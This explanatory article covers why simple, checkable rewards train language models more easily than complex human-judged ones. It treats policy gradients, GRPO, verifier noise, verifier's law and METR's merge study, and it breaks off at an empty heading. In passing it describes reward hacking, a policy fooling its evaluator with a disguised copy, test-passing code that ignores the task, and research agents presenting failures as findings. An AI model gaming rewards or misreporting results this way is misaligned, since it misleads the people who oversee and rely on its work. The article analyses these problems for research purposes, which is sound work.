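# Why simple, measurable rewards are easier to optimise than complex human-value rewards in reinforcement learning

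## Simple rewards, complex rewards and how training uses them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers had well-known successes with this method on Atari games and the board game Go, and developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now use it in the later stages of training. It has worked best where another program can do the scoring, for example by checking whether a player won or whether an answer matches the key. Progress has been slower where the score depends on human judgement, as it does for a short story or a piece of advice.

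### From score to update

Researchers call the program being trained the *policy*, because it is in effect a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Suppose a trainer gives a language model a maths problem. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, so four attempts at the same problem usually differ. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. A *verifier*, which may be a program, a trained model or a person, gives each rollout a number, the *reward*. A training update then changes the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that high-scoring rollouts become a little more likely and low-scoring ones a little less. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

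The formula behind the update is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ a rollout, $\theta$ the parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability of that rollout under the policy, and $J$ the average reward. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes that rollout more likely. The formula multiplies this direction by the reward minus a baseline $b$ and averages over rollouts. Each rollout therefore contributes a change that makes it more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below.

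The average reward is the sum over all rollouts of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of that sum is the average of $R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over rollouts, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling some. Probabilities always sum to one, so $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward therefore doesn't change the expected update, but it can make individual estimates less erratic.

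The algorithm uses $R(y)$ only as a number, regardless of how the verifier produced it. A poem that scores 0.8 goes through the same arithmetic as a proof that scores 0.8. Simple rewards must therefore be easier to optimise because of the scores themselves: how accurate they are, how many a developer can obtain, and how soon they arrive.

The baseline still needs a value. Proximal policy optimisation, the older standard algorithm, estimates it with a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which samples a group of rollouts on the same question and uses their average reward. The *advantage* of a rollout is how much better it scored than that average, and GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

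$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $m$ is the group's mean reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between a reward and $m$.

For example, a model generates a group of four rollouts for the question "What is 17 × 24?", and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its answer is 408 and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
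|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 508 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.43. The update raises the log-probability of rollout A with a weight of 1.73 and lowers that of the other three with a weight of 0.58 each. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every entry in the fourth column would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a group's update is the contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts multiplied by the standard deviation of its rewards, which is largest when half the group succeeds. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, doesn't divide by the standard deviation and uses the fourth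 column directly.

As DeepSeek uses it, GRPO also limits how strongly one update can act on a rollout's probability, and it penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point or from a recent copy of itself. Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if rollout A reached 408 through two errors that cancelled out, the update reinforces those errors along with everything else.

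The training loop also requires many scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, each of which needed a score.

### What counts as a simple reward

Most of the literature sorts tasks into "verifiable" and "non-verifiable". In a typical definition, from *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a task is verifiable if one can measure correctness against a definitive ground truth, as with a maths answer or a program that runs, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) further divides verifiable problems into those that a simple rule can grade and those where the grader must reason about whether two expressions are equivalent. Answers to the second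 kind are objectively right or wrong, but there may be no short program that can check them.

A *simple reward* is a verifiable reward that a short program can compute quickly, with little computation and without dispute, such as a game score or an answer match. A *complex reward* is a score meant to capture a goal that people recognise but cannot write down as a short program. Training on scores from a checking program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The best-known way of training on complex rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on human judgements (a *reward model*) supplies the score.

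Engineers prefer to score with a program wherever they can. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, a program returns the same score for the same output every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost. Because the computation is known, an engineer can also work out what the training is pushing the model towards. The book recommends making the task verifiable if at all possible, and many of its own tasks were chosen partly because they were verifiable. Comparisons of results should take this preference into account, since the tasks people report on are to some extent the ones that were easy to score.

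Developers of general-purpose models can't choose so freely, and they train on both simple and complex rewards. DeepSeek-AI used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for what *DeepSeek-R1* calls "complex and nuanced scenarios". R1's second reinforcement-learning stage used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking (gaining reward in ways that do not serve the goal). A year later, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) kept the same division. It used rule-based checkers for code and logic, and a reward model that compares answers with a fixed reference for tasks that rules can't check.

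Whether a reward is simple or complex is a separate question from whether it is true or a proxy. The *true reward* is what people want from the policy, and the *proxy reward* is the measurable stand-in that training uses. Simple rewards can also be proxies. For example, an answer match is a proxy if people want sound reasoning. The true and proxy rewards are the same or nearly the same in Go, where the aim is to win and the score records who won, but few tasks outside games are like this.

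### Four ways for a reward to be complex

People who call a reward complex may have quite different troubles in mind, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

The goal may be hard to write down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) treats this as central to the problem, because users have only an implicit understanding of what they are asking for. For example, most readers can tell a funny paragraph from a flat one within seconds and with little effort, and they often agree, but none of them could write a program that does the same.

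A reward that is easy to state can still be slow or expensive to evaluate. A program can check whether a change to a large piece of software passes its tests. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek-AI reported that it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, because each evaluation took so long, and that R1 had improved little on its predecessor there. Evaluation is more expensive still when it requires a person or a large model. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes this cost as a strict bottleneck on how far developers can scale such training.

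People disagree about some goals. If six readers in ten prefer one ending to a story and four prefer the other, a program that always picks the majority's favourite is wrong for four readers in ten, and better engineering cannot fix that. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes this formally. The reward for a given answer is fixed when the right output involves no subjective disagreement and a fast checker exists, but when people disagree, it varies with the person who gives it, and the variance of that noise grows in proportion to the disagreement. Leike and colleagues treat the question of whose preferences should count as outside the scope of a technical agenda, but a developer who trains one model for millions of users has to answer it, if only by choosing annotators.

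Finally, the result may arrive late. A new diet is easy to propose, and researchers can clearly measure whether people on it live longer, but doing so takes years. More funding can add participants but can't shorten the wait. A delay also makes it harder to tell which of the many things that happened in the meantime caused the result.

Useful research, one of the things people would most like to train for, has all four troubles at once.

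### A simple reward for a hard game

A task can have a simple reward and still be hard to perform. At the end of a game of Go, a short program can apply the rules and identify the winner, which is about as simple as a reward gets. But playing well is difficult. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) counted Go among the long-standing difficult problems on which the field had just made rapid progress. The result of a game also doesn't show which of its many moves won it. The algorithm has to work that out from a great number of games, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

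The simplicity of the reward even helped. In one game in 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, turned the game in its favour with Move 37, which "no human would have recommended", in the words of Leike and colleagues. A verifier that scored each move by expert approval would presumably have marked it down, but AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, so its policy was free to find the move.

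Tasks that are easy to do but hard to score are also common. Almost anyone can write a decent birthday greeting, but no short program can determine which of two greetings is warmer.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned the pattern into a slogan. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to verify. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work either way. An essay full of dubious claims may take longer to fact-check than it took to write. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

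1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: a trainer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

These properties correspond fairly well to the problems above. Disputed goals lack the first property, goals with late results lack the second, and goals that are expensive to evaluate usually lack the third. A goal that nobody can write down tends to lack the fourth, because any substitute score will track quality only loosely. The fifth matters in the training loop, because a group of rollouts with identical scores provides no learning signal. Wei's example of a problem with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven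 hexagons of side one, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on. Every valid attempt can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon. Right-or-wrong rewards lack the fifth property for any single answer, but Wei points out that averaging over many examples gives a success rate, which is continuous.

According to this explanation, learning is fastest when a trainer can take many update steps and each step carries a lot of signal. This fits the policy gradient reasonably well. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, reached a similar view in remarks that Willison (2025) reposted. He said the environment must allow fresh starts and many attempts, and have an automated way to reward each attempt. The first condition is a useful addition to Wei's list, since a policy that runs a real business cannot reset it to an earlier state and try again.

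Still, the law is an unproven generalisation from experience, and "proportional" is used loosely, since verifiability has no unit. The evidence for the law is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that benchmarks without those properties have difficulty becoming popular, so the popular ones include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The claim that AI will solve every solvable, checkable task is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task will be solved later.

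*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models both as solvers and as checkers of solutions. The models' accuracy at checking was high relative to their accuracy at solving on Sudoku, a logic puzzle known as 3SAT and two sets of maths problems. One of the maths sets was an outlier that some models may have been trained on. The results suggest that tasks differ in how much easier they are to check than to solve, but the experiment did not address whether that difference predicts how fast training goes.

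### Earlier statements of the problem

Safety researchers worried about complex rewards well before language models made them a commercial concern. In the mid-2010s, some of them studied what they called *reward engineering*, the task of scoring a policy's behaviour so that its best strategy for getting a high score is to behave well. They found that this is not easy even when the evaluator is smarter than the policy. Suppose the policy has to draw an original picture and instead makes a disguised copy. It needs only one source picture to do this, but the evaluator may have to compare the result with every picture in existence to catch it. Superior intelligence does not by itself remove this disadvantage, because the policy has information about how the picture was made that the evaluator lacks.

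"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) distinguishes a designer who has written down the wrong objective from one who has the right objective but cannot practically evaluate it often. Its example of the second is a robot that cleans an office. The true reward is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. No one will spend those hours on every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The paper calls the resulting problem scalable oversight. One approach it suggests is to show the robot the detailed verdict only occasionally and have it learn which of the easier signals predict that verdict, and under what conditions.

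Leike and colleagues, writing at DeepMind two years later, set out the contrast most plainly. Games make good research benchmarks because they come with a score or a clear winner. Answering emails or running a business comes with neither, and the objective is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. They proposed learning the reward from the user's feedback and then training on the learned reward. They state two assumptions behind this plan: that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The second is the asymmetry Wei described seven years later. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging an answer is no easier than giving one. For these, they suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to judge than to write.

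### Two kinds of competitiveness

The same paper also includes the requirement that training a system to do what users intend should have no drawback in cost or performance compared with other training methods, since developers would otherwise have a reason to use those methods. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, split this requirement in two. *Training competitiveness* means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* means that the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do, and so would be as useful as what rivals can build.

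A scoring method can fail either because it is too expensive to run or because its scores don't capture what people value. If a panel of experts spent ten minutes on each of the 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek-AI's run, the scores might be excellent, but the work would take nearly 900,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. A small model that rates each essay at a glance would be cheap, but could easily leave a developer with a system that nobody prefers to the one before it. Hubinger saw both problems in reinforcement learning generally. He argued that training in environments that involve the real world could be very expensive, more so if the features that keep the system aligned also make the environment harder to simulate, and that it is far from obvious how to build an environment that rewards something like good decision-making at all.

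It is still unclear whether a developer using complex rewards can pay for enough high-quality scores to keep pace with rivals who train on answer keys and test suites. It is also unclear whether the resulting system would be as good at work that requires judgement as systems trained on simple rewards are at mathematics and code.

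## How large the gap is

People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that machine learning would widen this gap by letting people try a huge number of strategies. He contrasted measurable goals, such as persuading someone or reducing reported crimes, with what people actually want, such as helping someone work out what is true or preventing crime. To achieve the harder goals, he wrote, people have to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. He feared that society would slowly break down as the measurable goals crowded out the important ones.

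Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, restated the premise as a claim that machine learning is "differentially good" at pursuing easy-to-measure goals. This could mean that the gap between performance on easy- and hard-to-measure goals grows from year to year. It could also mean that the gap is larger for machine-learning systems than for people, who also do better at what they can measure. A rising benchmark score is not enough to test either reading. The first requires repeated measurements on both kinds of goal, and the second requires a human baseline.

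### Gains where a program can check the answer

Game-playing programs supported the half of Christiano's prediction about measurable goals before he made it. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and the results of its own games. But these programs could only play games, so researchers could not use them to compare measurable goals with complex ones. Language models allow this comparison because the same model can solve equations and write essays.

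Scores have recently risen most steeply in mathematics. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

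These two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. The correction cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the valid ones. The effect of the simple reward is harder to estimate, because GPT-6 Astra presumably also differs from the 2025 models in size, training data and computing time per problem.

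AI models also score highly on science questions with known answers. Their accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, reached 93% in 2025, against 81.2% for human experts, according to *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an R&D World article on Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) reportedly beat human experts on several AI research tasks with a fixed metric, such as speeding up the training of a small language model (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

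### One patch, two verdicts

The clearest way to compare a simple score with a complex one is to apply both to the same work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this with code, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. In the benchmark, a patch (a proposed change to the code) counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. In real projects, a maintainer must also be willing to merge the patch.

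METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and had them review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them.

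METR corrected for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's merge rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score from the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than their average score from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. This gap is relative to human work, so it would have been zero if maintainers had accepted the models' test-passing patches as often as the human ones.

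The human baseline is imprecise, though. METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which rests on only 47 patches. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, making the average gap about 16 to 30 points. METR also warns that the conditions were unequal, because each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It suspects that better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review.

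The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches complicate the picture further. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and no short program could easily judge that. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem at all, so the tests had missed an ordinary bug. Part of the gap is therefore due to incomplete tests, and more thorough ones would close some of it. (Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI has pointed out, but METR found only one case of this among the 27 problems where it checked.)

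In 2025, METR ran a smaller exercise comparing one model's test results with code reviews by METR staff on 18 tasks. Those tasks were much larger (human solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample), so the two sets of results can't be combined into a trend.

### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues studied work that is harder for a program to score. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is facing data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional credits for computing hardware and full web access for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers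 then reviewed the agent's work on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1. Yet the agents had completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results, and they needed a human to fix only one technical fault. Twelve of the study's co-authors had made forecasts before seeing any results, and the engineering surprised them more than the rejections did. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

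The agents' ideas were often reasonable, and both reviewers noticed that the ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents had more trouble deciding what the evidence showed. They tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

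Both agents had access to AI reviewers, and the study's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests models are better at judging research than at doing it, but they acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

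Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Repeating one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different surrounding software produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one system is a less likely explanation.

Some of the failures involved things that are easy to measure. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a short program can check, and would have been disqualified before review. The agents also left more than half of their model-usage budget unspent, despite encouragement to use it. These mistakes look more like difficulty keeping track of instructions over several days than the result of lacking a simple reward.

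### Whether the gap has widened

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, state that the gap between open-ended and checkable domains has widened as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning on the checkable ones. They cite *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) for this claim. The gap matters in practice because, according to an estimate they cite, 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended work such as advice, explanations and creative writing.

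Zhang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has substantially improved performance in mathematics and code but "still struggles" on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. This is background to their experiments, not a finding. They measured how noisy a model judge's scores are and compared several training methods on travel planning, web research and writing. The comparisons include no checkable task and do not track a gap over time. The claim that the gap is widening may be true, but the paper cited for it does not establish it.

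METR's patches offer more direct evidence, because the five models came out at different times and each has both scores. The table gives METR's estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number in the last column means that scores from the tests rose faster than scores from the maintainers.

| Patches included | Average gap, in points | Change in the gap, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
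| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, without the human adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | +15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |

The gap appears in every row, but METR describes the evidence that it is widening as weak. With all five models included, the growth falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR drops GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark, the growth shrinks to well within the margin of error. In one project, the gap appears to have narrowed.

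Measuring the gap in percentage points can also be misleading, because the gap widens as pass rates rise, even if the average passing patch is no worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 60% of the patches that pass the tests. A model that passes on 40% of problems would have 24% of its patches merged, a gap of 16 points. A later model that passes on 80% would have 48% merged, a gap of 32 points.

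A yes-or-no verdict can also hide progress. The share of mergeable patches hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality, an improvement the merge rate doesn't reflect. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mostly in code quality.

AI agents also seem to be improving quickly outside benchmarks, on ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own estimates for its own staff's work. Because that work mixes checkable and uncheckable tasks, the figures don't show which kind agents are improving at faster.

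### Noise, difficulty and training effort

Even a gap that shows up reliably could have causes other than the reward. One possible cause is that progress on complex goals is hard to detect. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A process this noisy could easily miss a slight improvement in a model's papers. Closer analysis is slow. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the same team reports spending over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. By contrast, a program can rescore a maths benchmark whenever a new model appears. Researchers therefore have many more measurements of progress on checkable tasks, and Wei noted that popular benchmarks also tend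 to be checkable in the first place.

Tasks also differ in difficulty regardless of their reward. The models that scored 93% on GPQA's science questions were from the same generation as systems that scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, where the task is to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. On a test of reading analogue clocks, where answers are easy to check, the best model got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Because scores vary this much among checkable tasks, a low score on an open-ended task is weak evidence that its reward caused the low score.

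Separate work by METR (2026) gives an example with a very simple reward, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric* that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each one-percent gain, though it considers that figure very uncertain. The easy improvements had presumably gone after 77 earlier records, so further gains were hard to find even with a precise score.

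OpenAI's figures include the opposite case, work that is hard to score but apparently not hard to do. TechRadar, in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, gives estimated success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In a finer breakdown, agents succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. If only checkability mattered, we would expect agents to succeed more often at writing this software than at communication. But the communication tasks may have been shorter or held to a lower standard, and a badly judged message is easier to overlook than a program that crashes.

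What developers choose to train for also matters. *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, an article in The Decoder, describes SOOHAK, a benchmark built by 64 mathematicians. It has 340 hard problems and 99 deliberately flawed ones, where a model gets credit only for identifying the flaw. None of the models tested, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, spotted even half of the flaws. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with solving problems but did not have the same effect on spotting flawed ones. The benchmark's creators describe this skill as a target that current models "do not directly address". Because the flaws are known in advance, developers could reward models for finding them, so the weakness may simply reflect how few had tried. Newer models may well do better.

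Most of these studies can't separate the effect of the reward from other differences between tasks. METR's merge study partly does, because both scores apply to the same patch, which rules out differences in the task or the model. It can't rule out differences in training effort, since developers may have trained these models heavily to pass tests and much less to please maintainers.

Zhang and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the reward by changing it while keeping the task the same. They took one model that had already learned from examples of travel planning and trained copies of it on the same tasks with the same judge models. When the judge scored each plan separately, the average win rate against a set of reference plans was 16.4% both before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. When the judge compared plans in pairs and the reward came from their ranking in a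 tournament, the win rate rose to 41.8% (32.5% in a separate comparison with groups of eight rollouts). The tournament judge also saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, so the form of the score was not the only difference. The final win rates came from model judges, which may share some of the training judge's biases. Even so, the policy learned much more from the tournament reward, although the task was no easier or more checkable.

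## How noise and ties in the reward weaken learning

In Zhang and colleagues' travel-planning experiment, both rewards were meant to favour better plans, but the policy learned far more from one than from the other. The policy gradient depends only on differences between scores, so the policy learns slowly when those differences are often wrong or when few scores differ, and simple rewards can have both problems.

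### Random errors in a pass/fail reward

Suppose a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 but sometimes makes mistakes. It accepts correct answers at a rate TPR (the true positive rate) and wrong answers at a rate FPR (the false positive rate). If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid c] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,c$$

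Correct answers earn one point more than wrong ones with a perfect verifier, but only TPR − FPR more on average with this one, a difference called Youden's index. Every answer's expected reward also includes the same FPR term, which the baseline removes. The expected policy gradient is therefore the one a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by TPR − FPR. As long as this factor is positive, training moves in the right direction on average.

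A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 has a factor of 0.7, but most of the answers it rewards can still be wrong. If a model gets 10% of its answers right, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. Two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong, even though the verifier classifies 81% of all answers correctly.

A smaller average update would not matter much by itself, because the trainer could take larger steps. The bigger problem is that the mistakes make each estimate of the gradient less reliable. Its average shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR, while its random error grows roughly in line with the standard deviation of the rewards. Reliability improves only with the square root of the number of samples, so the number needed for the same signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of $1/\rho^2$, where

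$$\rho^2 = \frac{(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that are correct, $q$ is the share that earn a reward, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the noisy reward and the true one. (The formula assumes that $\nabla \log \pi$ is about the same size for right and wrong answers.) In the example, $q$ is 0.27 and $\rho^2$ is 0.49 × 0.09 / 0.197, or about 0.22, so the trainer needs roughly 4.5 times as many samples. The same verifier does much more damage when correct answers are rare:

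| Correct answers | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | Squared correlation | Samples needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 67% | 0.22 | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 96% | 0.03 | 34 times |

The kind of mistake the verifier makes also matters. A verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 has the same factor of 0.7, but training with it needs only 3.2 times as many samples when 10% of answers are correct. When most answers are wrong, wrongly accepting them increases the number of samples needed more than wrongly rejecting correct ones, and the reverse is true when most answers are right.

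A trainer who knows the verifier's error rates can correct the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a corrected reward, $(R - \text{FPR})/(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$, which in the example turns a reward of 1 into 1.14 and a reward of 0 into −0.29. The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, matching the true reward. But the correction scales up the noise as much as the signal, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. GRPO's own normalisation would also cancel it, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections directly to the update.

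All of this assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on the problem or the style of answer. Real verifiers, even simple ones, often break this assumption. A program that compares text may consistently reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one maths dataset in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct.

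### When every rollout gets the same score

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can leave a policy with nothing to learn, because a GRPO group whose rollouts all score alike gives no learning signal. With a pass/fail reward, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both passes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts per group and a 1% success rate, about 7.7% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect rollouts. The other 92% take compute to generate but provide no learning signal. The share of mixed groups rises to 57% at a success rate of 10% and 99% at 50%, then falls back to 7.7% at 99%, where nearly every group is all correct.

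For the same number of rollouts, larger groups yield fewer mixed groups (those with both successes and failures) on average. At a 1% success rate, one group of 64 rollouts has a 47% chance of being mixed, while eight groups of 8, each on a similar problem, would yield 0.6 mixed groups on average.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model the speed of training under GRPO. Their model treats each problem separately. With a perfect verifier, the success rate $p$ grows at a speed proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, so progress is fastest at a success rate of 50% and about 127 times slower at 1%. The policy makes no progress on a problem it never solves, because there is no correct rollout to reinforce. In real training, though, practice on easier problems may help the policy solve harder ones.

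Verifier mistakes break ties, but they don't help the model learn. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts wrong answers 20% of the time, the group gets mixed scores 83% of the time. The update then favours whichever wrong answers the verifier happened to accept. When only 1% of rollouts are correct, such groups outnumber groups that contain both right and wrong answers by about ten to one.

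A graded reward can break ties more usefully. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) train models on short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward is the share of tests passed. Suppose that of eight programs, one passes two tests, three pass one and four pass none. An all-or-nothing reward would give all eight a zero. With the graded reward, the best program gets an advantage of 1.98, the next three get 0.54 each, and the last four get −0.90 each.

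Partial credit helps only if partial success leads towards a solution. A program that always returns the same number may pass one test without attempting the task, and the graded reward would reinforce it. Plesner and colleagues did not compare graded and all-or-nothing rewards, so their results don't show how much partial credit helps.

Variation in the rewards also affects whether to use a verifier. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare training on a verifier's scores with training on expert solutions in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. They prove that the verifier has the advantage when the starting model's rewards vary widely on a given problem and the model has a reasonable chance of beating its own average.

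### Accurate scores that are nearly equal

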